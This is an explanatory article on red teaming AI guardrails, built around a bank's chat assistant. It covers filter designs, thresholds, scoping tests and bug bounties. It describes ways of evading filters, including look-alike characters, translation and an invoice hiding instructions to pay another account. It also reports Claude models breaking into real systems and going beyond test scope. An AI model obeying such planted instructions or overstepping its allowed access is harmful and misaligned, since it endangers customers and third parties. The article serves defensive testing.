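# Red Teaming of Deployed AI Guardrails and Its Place in Release Pipelines

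## What AI guardrails are and what it means to red team them

An AI guardrail is a component outside a model that checks the model's inputs, outputs, or attempted actions against a policy. Some guardrails are lists of banned phrases, and others are themselves language models. Companies add them because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fail to do so, and because no general-purpose model comes with a particular company's rules built in. Red teaming a guardrail means deliberately attacking it, as a hostile or merely persistent user would, to find where it fails before such a user does.

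The meaning of "guardrail" varies. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform uses the word for a named set of controls, each of which specifies a risk, where to scan for it, and what action to take. In the stricter sense used here, a model's trained refusals are not a guardrail because they are part of the model's own weights (the numbers set during training). Trained refusals, guardrails, account checks and monitoring together make up the safeguard stack.

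### One request through a bank's assistant

Suppose a retail bank's app has a chat assistant that can answer questions about accounts and move money. A customer uploads a photo of a plumber's invoice for £240 and asks the assistant to pay it.

The message first reaches an input filter, which looks for anything the bank does not want its model to handle. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent with no guardrails, which might explain how to commit cheque fraud, reply to profanity or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. Only the first is dangerous, but a bank may well want to stop all three.

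Our customer's request passes and goes to the model along with the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions. The model could still refuse, but it reads the invoice and proposes a tool call, a structured request to another program, to send £240 to the specified account. Before the payment system acts, another guardrail checks that the amount is above zero, that the payee's bank is real, and that the sum is within the customer's daily limit. Once the payment has gone through, the model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it for things like another customer's details or investment advice the bank isn't licensed to give.

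Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Forty blocked messages from one account in an evening are a stronger sign of abuse than one odd question. On its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if the abuse continues. These customers are mostly organisations building on the model, but a bank could treat its account holders similarly.

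*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant already in use. Ryt AI is the main interface of a licensed Malaysian bank, and when the paper was written it had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. A request passes through a guardrail model, then a classifier that works out what the customer wants, then an agent that prepares the action, and finally a confirmation step. Even if an attacker talks the model into proposing a bad transfer, the bank's back end still checks the balance, applies transfer limits and screens for money laundering. The customer then has to approve, decline or edit a summary of the payment. Transfers between people that exceed 250 ringgit, singly or in a day's total, also need a second proof of identity.

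Vendors divide the path from input to output differently. Microsoft offers four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of "rail", including one for documents the system retrieves and one that steers the conversation. NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, which suggests that many systems have no guardrails in between.

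### How a layer reaches its verdict

The simplest guardrails are rules, such as a transfer limit or a blocklist. Rules are fast and predictable, and they are the right choice for a question like "is this amount over the limit?" They do badly with language because the same request can be worded in many ways.

A small classifier works better. It is a model trained on labelled examples to return a score, usually the probability that a text breaks the policy. "Small" can mean 0.8 billion parameters, the size of the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply when it monitors 64 replies at once. But a classifier learns the patterns in its training data, and attackers can write text that doesn't fit them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari,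 2026) reports a study in which invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar alterations got past widely deployed guardrails, in some cases every time.

The third option is a language model as judge, which receives the policy and the text and returns a verdict, with reasons if the bank wants them. It suits questions that need background knowledge or several steps of reasoning, but it is slow and expensive. Spring (2026), which makes a widely used Java framework, cites a study of a specialised yes-or-no model that came within three points of a leading chat model on classification tasks, took a median of 0.15 seconds and cost under 1% as much. The specialised model fell behind on tasks that required reasoning, such as mathematics, code and logic. A judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can target the judge as well as the assistant.

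In practice, designers stack these guardrails. Flowable, a maker of workflow software, recommends lightweight parameter checks for obvious problems, outside services for standard safety checks and a language model for whatever needs interpretation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a small classifier placed in front of a better one about three times its size. The small classifier screened all traffic and sent roughly a tenth of it to the larger one. It could flag traffic more readily because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal.

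A filter enforces only the policy it was given, whatever its mechanism. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing open-source guardrails on material from red teaming at Bloomberg and found that they missed most of the finance-specific risks. The study concerned capital markets, so the finding does not apply directly to a high-street bank, but there is no obvious reason to expect a filter trained to spot hate speech and weapons to catch misleading investment advice. One remedy is to describe what the assistant is for as well as what it must not do. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) pairs a blocklist of prohibited behaviour with an allowlist of what the agent's responses should look like. The chocolate cake example fails the allowlist even if nobody thought to ban it. The framework uses one language model to check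 both inputs and outputs, which makes it easier to run, but a tester would want to know whether a disguise that gets past the input check also gets past the output check.

### When an output filter acts

Models write in tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. Most chat products stream the reply, showing it as the model produces it, so the output filter can act at several moments.

An output filter that waits for the whole reply has the most context, but by then the customer has either looked at an empty screen for some seconds or already read the text. Some products skip the check instead. TrueFoundry's gateway for AI traffic, for example, does not run output guardrails on streamed replies because the guardrails need the complete response. A bank that turned on streaming through such a gateway to make its app feel faster would lose its output filter without changing the filter's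 settings.

At the other extreme, the filter scores every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that receives the user's prompt at the same time as the assistant does, then labels each token of the answer as it arrives as safe, unsafe or possibly controversial. But half a sentence is often ambiguous. "People who launder money usually begin by" could lead into an explanation of why the bank has held a payment, or into a set of instructions. Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming creates two errors of its own, stopping a reply that would have stayed harmless and stopping a harmful one only after the user has seen the harm. Their guard cuts the stream if a single token scores at least 0.975, which catches very short harmful answers, or if two in a row score at least 0.70, which catches gradual drift.

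As a compromise, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check replies sentence by sentence in *SentGuard*. Their filter holds each sentence in a buffer, checks it while the model writes the next one, and releases it only if it passes. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. They argue that token filters raise more false alarms, but their results are mixed. The sentence filter caught harm sooner than the token-level version of Qwen3Guard on all four outside benchmarks, but Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer safe replies on two of them.

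AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for a cloud guardrail. The default mode holds back each chunk of text until the scan finishes. A faster mode sends chunks immediately and scans them afterwards, so unsuitable text may appear before the block takes effect. A tester who does not know which mode is on cannot interpret a harmful sentence that appears briefly and then stops.

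Whether a filter reads the reply alone or together with the user's question also matters, because coded language can look innocent without the question. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output filters with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, attackers found about half as many serious breaks per query, though the lower rate is based on only two breaks.

### Missed attacks and over-blocking

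A guardrail can fail by letting through something the policy forbids (a missed attack, or false negative) or by stopping a legitimate request (over-blocking, or a false positive). *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since blocking everything makes a guard sound and passing everything makes it permissive, but neither guard would be useful in practice.

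Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, depending on their threshold. Say the bank's input filter gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at or above the threshold. The four messages and scores below are invented.

| Message | Attack? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for her balance | No | 0.02 |
| Self-described novelist asks how to forge a cheque that will clear | Yes | 0.58 |
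| Fraud victim asks how thieves clone cards | No | 0.64 |
| User asks outright for help laundering cash | Yes | 0.96 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the filter stops the launderer, misses the "novelist" and blocks no honest customers. To catch the novelist, the bank has to lower the threshold to 0.58 or below, which also blocks the fraud victim. No threshold gets all four right, because the scores of attacks and honest questions overlap.

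The filter blocks any message whose score s is at or above the threshold t. The miss rate is the share of attacks with s < t, and the over-blocking rate is the share of legitimate messages with s ≥ t. If t is lowered, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before and perhaps more, so the miss rate falls or stays the same, while the over-blocking rate rises or stays the same. Raising t has the opposite effect.

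Honest messages vastly outnumber attacks at a bank, so even a tiny over-blocking rate annoys many people. To limit over-blocking, Cunningham and colleagues first set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well attackers did against it. On live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. Some of those flags and refusals were presumably correct, so these figures are upper limits on the over-blocking rates.

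As that improvement suggests, the trade-off applies to a given classifier, and a better classifier can reduce both errors, though building one is hard. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe in their training data. False alarms halved, but the share of harmful replies the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. Pairing each safe reply with a harmful one to the same question worked much better, cutting false alarms by 38% while raising the overall score on six benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes less success with another compact guard. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, catching more disguised attacks repeatedly meant blocking more disguised but harmless messages, and blocking fewer harmless messages meant missing more attacks.

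It also helps to check whether a lower threshold makes a guardrail block more or less. In Microsoft's severity settings, "Low" blocks the most because it flags everything of low severity and above, but the documentation labels it "least restrictive".

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its policy forbids. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most or all of the forbidden requests in some domain. It is a much bigger worry because whoever finds it does not need a new method for each request.

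In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, and those instructions divert the model from the user's task. The user may be innocent. In the example of the plumber's invoice, the sender could add a line, too faint for the customer to notice, that tells any AI system processing the file to pay a different account. A filter that checks only typed messages would miss this, because the customer typed nothing suspicious. A scan of the document, a check on the tool call, or a customer who reads the confirmation screen carefully could help.

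People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, partly because the wording of the attacks can be similar. Microsoft's documentation calls the first "user prompt attacks" and the second "indirect attacks". The difference matters when a bank is deciding whether to suspend an account. Suspension is a reasonable response to a jailbreak, because the account holder is the attacker, but after an injection it would punish the victim.

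### How this differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. It is easy to rerun and good for comparing products, but its items don't change in response to the guardrail being tested, so it can miss weaknesses. An early version of the guard built by Lenin and colleagues scored 72.8 out of 100 across six public benchmarks. They then tested it on matched pairs, each containing the same question with one safe answer and one harmful answer, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had largely learned to judge the question and ignore the reply. Someone had to suspect this weakness and build a test for it. Red teamers work in the same way. They watch what the guardrail stops, form a theory about why, and change the attack. An attack that changes in response to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

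A penetration test looks for flaws in ordinary software, such as a payment interface that lets one customer query another's account. The bank needs this test too, but even on fully patched servers its assistant could still explain cheque forgery to anyone who asks in the right way. The two kinds of testing overlap when the assistant calls a tool, because the damage from a successful prompt injection depends on what the payment system allows the assistant to do.

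Red teaming the bare model shows what it will do without filters, but the results carry over poorly to the deployed system. An input filter may stop an attack that works on the bare model, and a tool or a careless system prompt may create a vulnerability that the bare model didn't have. Configuration alone can also create one. On Microsoft's platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool calls, nothing scans them, however strict the model's own settings are. Testers therefore have to specify the exact combination of model, prompt, guardrails, tools and settings they are testing. Lenin and colleagues attack their two guards together every week and trace each successful attack to the layer that should have stopped it, so the engineers know which layer to fix.

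### Origins, and the pace of software releases

Red teaming comes from computer security, where a red team attacks its own organisation to find gaps in procedures and staff habits as well as in machines. Two studies from 2022 did much to bring the practice to language models. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to write attacks and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. Both studies tested research models rather than products with layers of filters, but the split between human attackers and automated attack generators goes back to them.

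Most companies now ship software through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). In continuous integration, programmers merge small changes into a shared codebase, often many times a day, and each change triggers an automatic build and a batch of tests. Continuous delivery automatically prepares the versions that pass for release, using release gates, which are rules that let a version through, hold it for review or block it. Miyai (2026), in *Catching poor LLM performance and accuracy before deployment*, gives an average of 64 code changes a day for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The bank's assistant also changes whenever someone edits the system prompt, moves a threshold, connects a new tool or switches to a newer model. Some of these changes are repairs. At Ryt Bank, Chua and colleagues write, staff can respond to a newly reported jailbreak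 within hours by adding a phrase to the guardrail's prompt. But a phrase added in a hurry can also block honest customers, and the previous week's attack results come from a version of the system that the bank no longer runs.

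## Setting the scope of a test

The scope of a red-team test is a short document, written before testing begins, that sets out what the testers will attack, whom they will imitate and what will count as success. Its core is the threat model, a description of the attacker and the defender. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a study of whether chatbots reveal a secret string placed in their system prompts, describes both in a few lines. The defender controls the system prompt but not the model's weights. The attacker is a user who can send any message, switch languages and react to refusals, but who learns only from the replies. An attack succeeds if the exact string appears in a reply. Attacks through documents and tools are out of scope, so a good result does not show that a chatbot is safe against them.

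The bank also has to decide which harms to test for, which attackers to simulate, what those attackers can see, how long they try, which languages and input types to cover, and which layers to test. It helps to make these decisions in this order because each one narrows the next.

### Harms and attackers

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right answer depends on judgement or context, such as bias and data privacy. That scope makes sense for comparing dozens of models, but a bank can't use it to test its own assistant. Leaking customer data and straying into investment advice are among the assistant's most likely failures, and whether a reply does either depends heavily on context.

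The bank's usage policy is a better starting point. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends turning each rule about users into a requirement on the safeguards. For example, "Customers must not use the assistant to launder money" becomes "the safeguards must prevent customers from getting help with money laundering", which a tester can try to disprove. The institute also suggests stating which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes.

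The likely attacker depends on the harm. Someone who wants help laundering money probably has an account and plenty of time, while someone who wants to redirect a payment may have no account and be able only to send a customer an invoice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stage of the attack and the likely damage, and also using them as test cases.

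A test needs to limit what the attacker can change. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes an automated attacker that may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instruction file. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules. Without them, a test could count an attack as successful even if it rewrote everything the assistant reads, which someone sending a fraudulent invoice could not do.

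### What the attacker can see

Testers usually describe access as black-box (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs), white-box (the attacker has the weights) or grey-box (something in between). These labels are too coarse for a stack of guardrails. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) also consider how far an attacker can separate the layers, from querying each one alone to seeing only the final result. In their main case, the attacker has to go through the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked a message.

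An attacker who knows that the input filter stopped a message can work on getting past that filter and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. The bank may unintentionally reveal which filter stopped a message. Even if every refusal has the same wording, an instant refusal probably came from the input filter, and one that cuts off a half-written answer probably came from the output filter. If the bank uses a guard model that anyone can download, attackers can also practise on their own copy.

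Giving testers more access than a real attacker would have is usually worthwhile, because it helps them find faults faster. But they should then repeat each successful attack through the ordinary app, seeing only what a customer would see, and record both results.

### Tries and time

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office got feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from all four chatbots, in under 12 hours each. Twelve hours can therefore be plenty of time to find a failure, but it is much too short to show that none exists. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's classifiers, four jailbreaks got the older system to answer all eight target questions in substantial detail, and finding one took 27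 hours on average. The only such jailbreak against its replacement took 100 hours. The replacement would have passed a 12-hour test, and the older system might well have passed too.

Testers' skill matters as much as the hours they spend. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for a later, cheaper version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The scope should therefore state the hours, the number of queries, the tools and the testers' experience.

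The scope should also state how many attempts each scenario gets and how the team chose the scenarios. The attacker in *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection through business software, gets five attempts and adapts after each one. Its 215 scenarios come from a pool of 1,731 and include only those that had already worked at least partly against one model, so the paper treats its success rates as upper bounds on what a random sample would show. A test set that a bank builds from past incidents has the same bias. Such a set is fine for finding faults, but its success rate is a poor estimate of how often attacks in general succeed.

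### Languages and input types

The usual worry is that safeguards weaken outside English. Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that harmful requests machine-translated into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) cites this result as a reason for building its test set.

The pattern across languages is less uniform now. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Many GPT models did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek one, failed most often in English. A bank therefore can't use English results to predict whether a guardrail will do better or worse in another language.

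The study concerned models, but separate filters have their own language problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can score well in English and much worse in other languages because its training did not cover them. Non-Latin script alone can also raise a guard's "unsafe" score, so the assistant might block ordinary questions from a customer who writes in Bengali. The test therefore needs legitimate messages as well as attacks in each language.

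Translating test messages is an inexpensive way to start, but Zhang and colleagues traced some of their oddest results to severe mistranslations. Zaghouani and colleagues had their 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, but in the formal standard language, and they note that people often express harmful things in dialect or slang. The bank should ask native speakers to write test messages the way customers text. It should also run each message several times, because Zhang and colleagues found that answers in less-resourced languages varied more between runs.

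Input types need the same treatment. The bank's assistant accepts typed text, photos and PDFs, so testers should try each attack in all three.

### One guardrail or the whole system

To test one guardrail alone, testers send messages straight to it and record its verdicts. This is quick and shows exactly where a fault is. Attacking the whole assistant shows whether the fault matters. For example, the input filter may miss a user who poses as a novelist to get help forging a cheque, but the model may refuse anyway. The engineers still need to fix the filter, although the bank has not yet been harmed. The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) puts attacks with individual prompts before attacks on the entire system, which makes sense because the quicker tests come first.

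It is tempting to skip the second step and multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with assumed rather than measured rates. The model refuses 60% of direct injections, the input classifier stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. The share that gets through all three is

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%.

The 6% estimate is right only if the layers fail independently. If the same disguises fool all three layers, the share of attacks that get past all of them could be as high as 30%, the miss rate of the best single layer. Testers can't use layer tests to distinguish 6% from 30% unless they run the same attacks through every layer and compare the failures attack by attack.

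The example also shows that a layer helps little when the attack is not visible in the text it checks. When the instructions are in a retrieved document, 80% of attacks get past the model alone, and adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%. Requests for documents that the user has no right to read always get past the model and both filters, and only access controls on the documents stop them.

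AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that one safe prompt and one bad prompt are not enough to test an application that routes its traffic through outside filters. For the bank, a whole-system test has to cover at least these paths:

- Direct calls to the model. A background job or an old version of the app may still have permission to call the model without passing through the filters. Testers try it from every service that holds a key, and the call should fail.
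- Tool actions. A reply can look harmless while the payment behind it is not. Testers attempt forbidden transfers and check the payment system's records as well as the chat.
- Text in retrieved documents. Testers put instructions in an invoice, an email and a web page, then ask the assistant to do something ordinary with each.
- Filter outages. Testers make a filter time out or return an error in the middle of a conversation. A system that fails closed stops the traffic, and one that fails open lets it through unchecked.

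### From a policy line to a criterion

Suppose the bank's policy reads "the assistant must not help with fraud", and the assistant explains how cheque fraud works. Reviewers will disagree about whether this is education or help with fraud.

Leaks are relatively easy to confirm. The chatbots in *ACEA* (2026) held made-up account numbers and override codes, so the testers could check a suspected leak against a known list. The bank can do the same by filling its test environment with invented customers, though an exact-match rule will miss a leak that the assistant paraphrases.

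Testers need a finer scale to grade advice. Anthropic's classifier tests counted an answer as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a different approach used by Scale AI, a company that red teams models for developers. Graders score the request before they see the reply, because the same request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. They judge the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They make no allowance for a cover story, such as a fictional setting.

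The two scores together determine whether a finding's severity is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working vulnerability scanner is a P2 finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a P0 if the user named a target.

The bank could rewrite its policy line: "A reply fails if it gives a method or material for taking money by deception that goes beyond our public fraud warnings, unless the customer asked in order to protect themselves and received no ready-to-use material." An invented severity table in Scale AI's style makes the line easier to apply.

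| Request, scored first | Reply explains in general terms | Reply gives a method | Reply gives ready-to-use material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection or curiosity | Pass | Pass | P2 |
| Fraud, no victim named | Pass | P2 | P1 |
| Fraud against a named victim | Pass | P1 | P0 |

The novelist's request belongs in the middle row because a novel doesn't need working instructions for cheque fraud. The fraud victim's question about how thieves clone cards belongs in the top row, and refusing to answer it also counts as a failure. Before testing starts, two reviewers should separately score a few dozen old conversations and reword the criterion wherever they disagree. Even with a good criterion, a human or machine scorer can still make mistakes.

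In a simpler test in September 2026, Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics. A language model marked each reply as a violation if the reply was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which has open weights (anyone can download it), produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

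The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in wording, but each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. Oathout and colleagues advise testing models the way attackers use them, as coding agents that write and run programs, so the low figures may make the closed models look safer than they are. A violation rate under 1% could also mean either that a model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones or that it refuses nearly everything related to security.

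### Legitimate requests in the test set

Testers can't distinguish a filter that recognises attacks from one that refuses almost everything if they test only with attacks. To make the comparison fair, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted every set of filters to refuse 15% of harmless queries. They call that rate impractically high and chose it to favour the defenders. A bank that tested its filter at such a setting would get excellent results, but the filter would refuse too many harmless queries for the bank to launch it.

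The most useful legitimate requests to include in a test resemble attacks. To measure how often models refuse honest security work, Scale Labs used 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber-defence competition, where defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. The bank can similarly use its call-centre records, with personal details removed, in which customers ask how a scam worked, why the bank froze a payment, or whether a text message is genuine. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, which catches a filter that reacts to the topic alone.

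### Matching production

A test result applies to the system that the testers attacked, which is not always the one customers use. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, in which about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the public website, so the objection may not change much, but testing only the public product would have avoided it.

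Sometimes the tested system deliberately differs from the deployed one. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services. It tests open-weight models without any safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker, who can run them that way. A bank that puts filters around an open-weight model can't use that score to estimate its own risk.

Test results depend on settings as well as versions. Zhang and colleagues ran each model at four levels of randomness, and within model families, models tended to fail more often at the more random settings. The bank should record the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, along with the randomness setting, every threshold, the streaming mode and the tools' permissions.

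Error handling is easy to forget. A test environment with little traffic and generous time limits may never produce a filter timeout, while the live system may produce hundreds on payday. If the live system fails open, it lets requests through unchecked when the filter times out, and a test without timeouts can't reveal this weakness. Some differences between the test and live systems are unavoidable, since testers shouldn't attempt theft on real accounts, but the scope should list them.

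### Permission, provider terms and dangerous outputs

Testers need written permission from someone with authority over the assistant, the payment system and the data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt the formal rules of engagement that computer security teams already use. These rules set out what testers may access and when they must stop.

The environment for testing a bank's assistant should have no route to live payments, and someone should try to find one before the attacks begin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*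 (2026) covers a test in which the evaluators had enabled internet access on purpose. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. These were tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, so they were riskier than anything a bank would plan. But a bank's assistant can also take actions, and telling it that the money isn't real won't stop a transfer if it has access to live payments.

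The scope also depends on what the model's provider and any outside filter service allow. To a provider, a red team looks like an abusive customer, so it may suspend the team's account. The bank should check each provider's terms, get permission where they require it, and test from a separate account so that a suspension doesn't take down the live assistant.

A successful test can produce something dangerous, such as a usable fraud script. Testers should stop once they have enough to prove the failure, keep the full text in a restricted store, and put only a description and a reference number in the engineers' tickets. They should never try out a script on real people. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, a report by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, recommends giving outside testers only the access the job requires, as little data as possible, and an end date.

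### The OWASP manual's eight phases

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guides, divides the red teaming process into eight phases. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) came out in October. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes the phases as they stood in the July draft.

| Phase | Main work |
|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives, assemble the team, agree the rules of engagement |
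| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's design and defences from its behaviour |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks |
| Persistence | See whether a compromise outlasts the session or gains wider powers |
| Impact assessment | Measure what the attack exposed and how severe it is |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them |
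| Remediation | Pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and add it to the regression tests |

The mapping and remediation phases suit guardrail tests well. Mapping finds the paths that have no filter. Other phases fit less well. Reconnaissance includes working out which model family a system uses from the way it refuses requests, but the bank's own testers can look that up, so this is useful only for learning what an outsider could discover. Exploitation includes poisoning training data and copying the model, neither of which tests a filter. Persistence has little meaning for a filter that judges each message separately, though it matters if the assistant keeps notes between sessions.

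A bigger problem is that the sequence follows an attacker, so it misses failures that happen without one, such as a filter that times out on payday or blocks a customer's honest question. The draft includes the false-positive rate among its reporting measures, but a team can't calculate that rate if it collected no legitimate requests during planning.

### A scope for the bank's assistant

The names and numbers here are invented, but a real scope could be about this long.

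| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System under test | Assistant release 41, with the live prompt, filters, thresholds, streaming mode, time limits and error rules |
| Known differences | Invented customers; payments go to a dummy ledger |
| Harms | Unauthorised payments; leaks of customer data; help with fraud or laundering; unlicensed investment advice |
| Attackers | A customer with one account; an outsider who can alter one document that the customer uploads |
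| Access | Testers see which layer blocked each attempt, then repeat every success with a customer's view |
| Effort | Four testers, two with fraud experience, for ten days; 20,000 automated attempts; ten tries per scenario |
| Languages and inputs | English, Polish, Bengali and Welsh, written by native speakers; text, photos and PDFs |
| Layers and paths | Each filter alone, then the whole system, including direct model calls, tool actions, retrieved text and filter outages |
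| Success | Any payment the customer did not approve; any planted record in a reply; any P0–P2 result under the fraud criterion; any recommendation to buy or sell a named investment |
| Severity of payments and leaks | P0 if the attack works repeatedly through the ordinary app; P1 if it works once; P2 if it needs the testers' extra access |
| Legitimate requests | 5,000 from call-centre records, at least 1,000 of them about fraud; every refusal goes to a reviewer |
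| Permission | Signed by the heads of payments, security and data protection; providers notified; separate test accounts |
| Stop and call | Any contact with a live account, a real customer's data or an outside system |
| Dangerous outputs | Restricted store, deleted after 90 days; descriptions only in tickets |
| Expiry | The results lapse when anyone changes the model, prompt, filters, thresholds or tools |

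## Testing by human experts, bug bounties and public contests

The scope for the bank's assistant allows four testers ten days but does not specify who they should be. The bank could use its own staff, hire a specialist firm or offer prizes to members of the public. The largest AI developers also have their systems tested by government institutes. The choice affects which faults come to light, because testers must know how to look for a fault and have a reason to report it.

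### Four arrangements

| | Internal specialists | Contracted experts | Government institutes | Open bounties and contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Staff who build or secure the system | Security firms and vetted individuals | Public-sector researchers | Anyone, or anyone whose application succeeds |
| What they may see | Code, thresholds and logs | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes a model without filters | Non-public versions and details that the developer shares | A user's view, often with target questions and feedback |
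| What earns them money | A salary | Time, or an agreed piece of work | A salary | Successful breaks |
| How long it runs | Continuously | Days or weeks | Hours to weeks per system, repeated for new models | A week to two months |
| What they tend to find | Configuration errors and unfiltered paths | Routes through several layers | Universal jailbreaks in areas such as weapons and hacking | Unusual ideas, and tricks that work on many models |

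Real programmes mix these approaches. Internal staff can trace a failure to a line of code, but they share the designers' assumptions about what an attacker would try. Outsiders are less likely to share those assumptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes how expert organisations try to get past all the company's defences against misuse for hacking, as a well-resourced attacker would.

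The UK AI Security Institute is the best-documented of the government testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, and the institute's testers found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards they attacked. The red team also automates attacks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), when one chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. Government institutes also help developers improve their own tests. In May 2026, Microsoft announced joint work on shared datasets and repeatable methods in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

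A high-street bank is unlikely to get an institute to test its guardrails, which leaves internal staff, contracted experts and a bounty. It makes sense to use them in that order, because otherwise the bank will pay outsiders for faults that its own engineers could have found quickly.

### Anthropic's first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to test an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of them chosen after a Claude model had scored their answers for effort, skill and ethics. It counted 183 people as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters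 at least three times.

Testers received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find one method that would get the system to answer all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answer. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

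The team estimated the effort by dividing usage logs into short periods, counting those in which each person was active, and calibrating the total against 69 testers' own reports. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious, close to the interval's lower bound.

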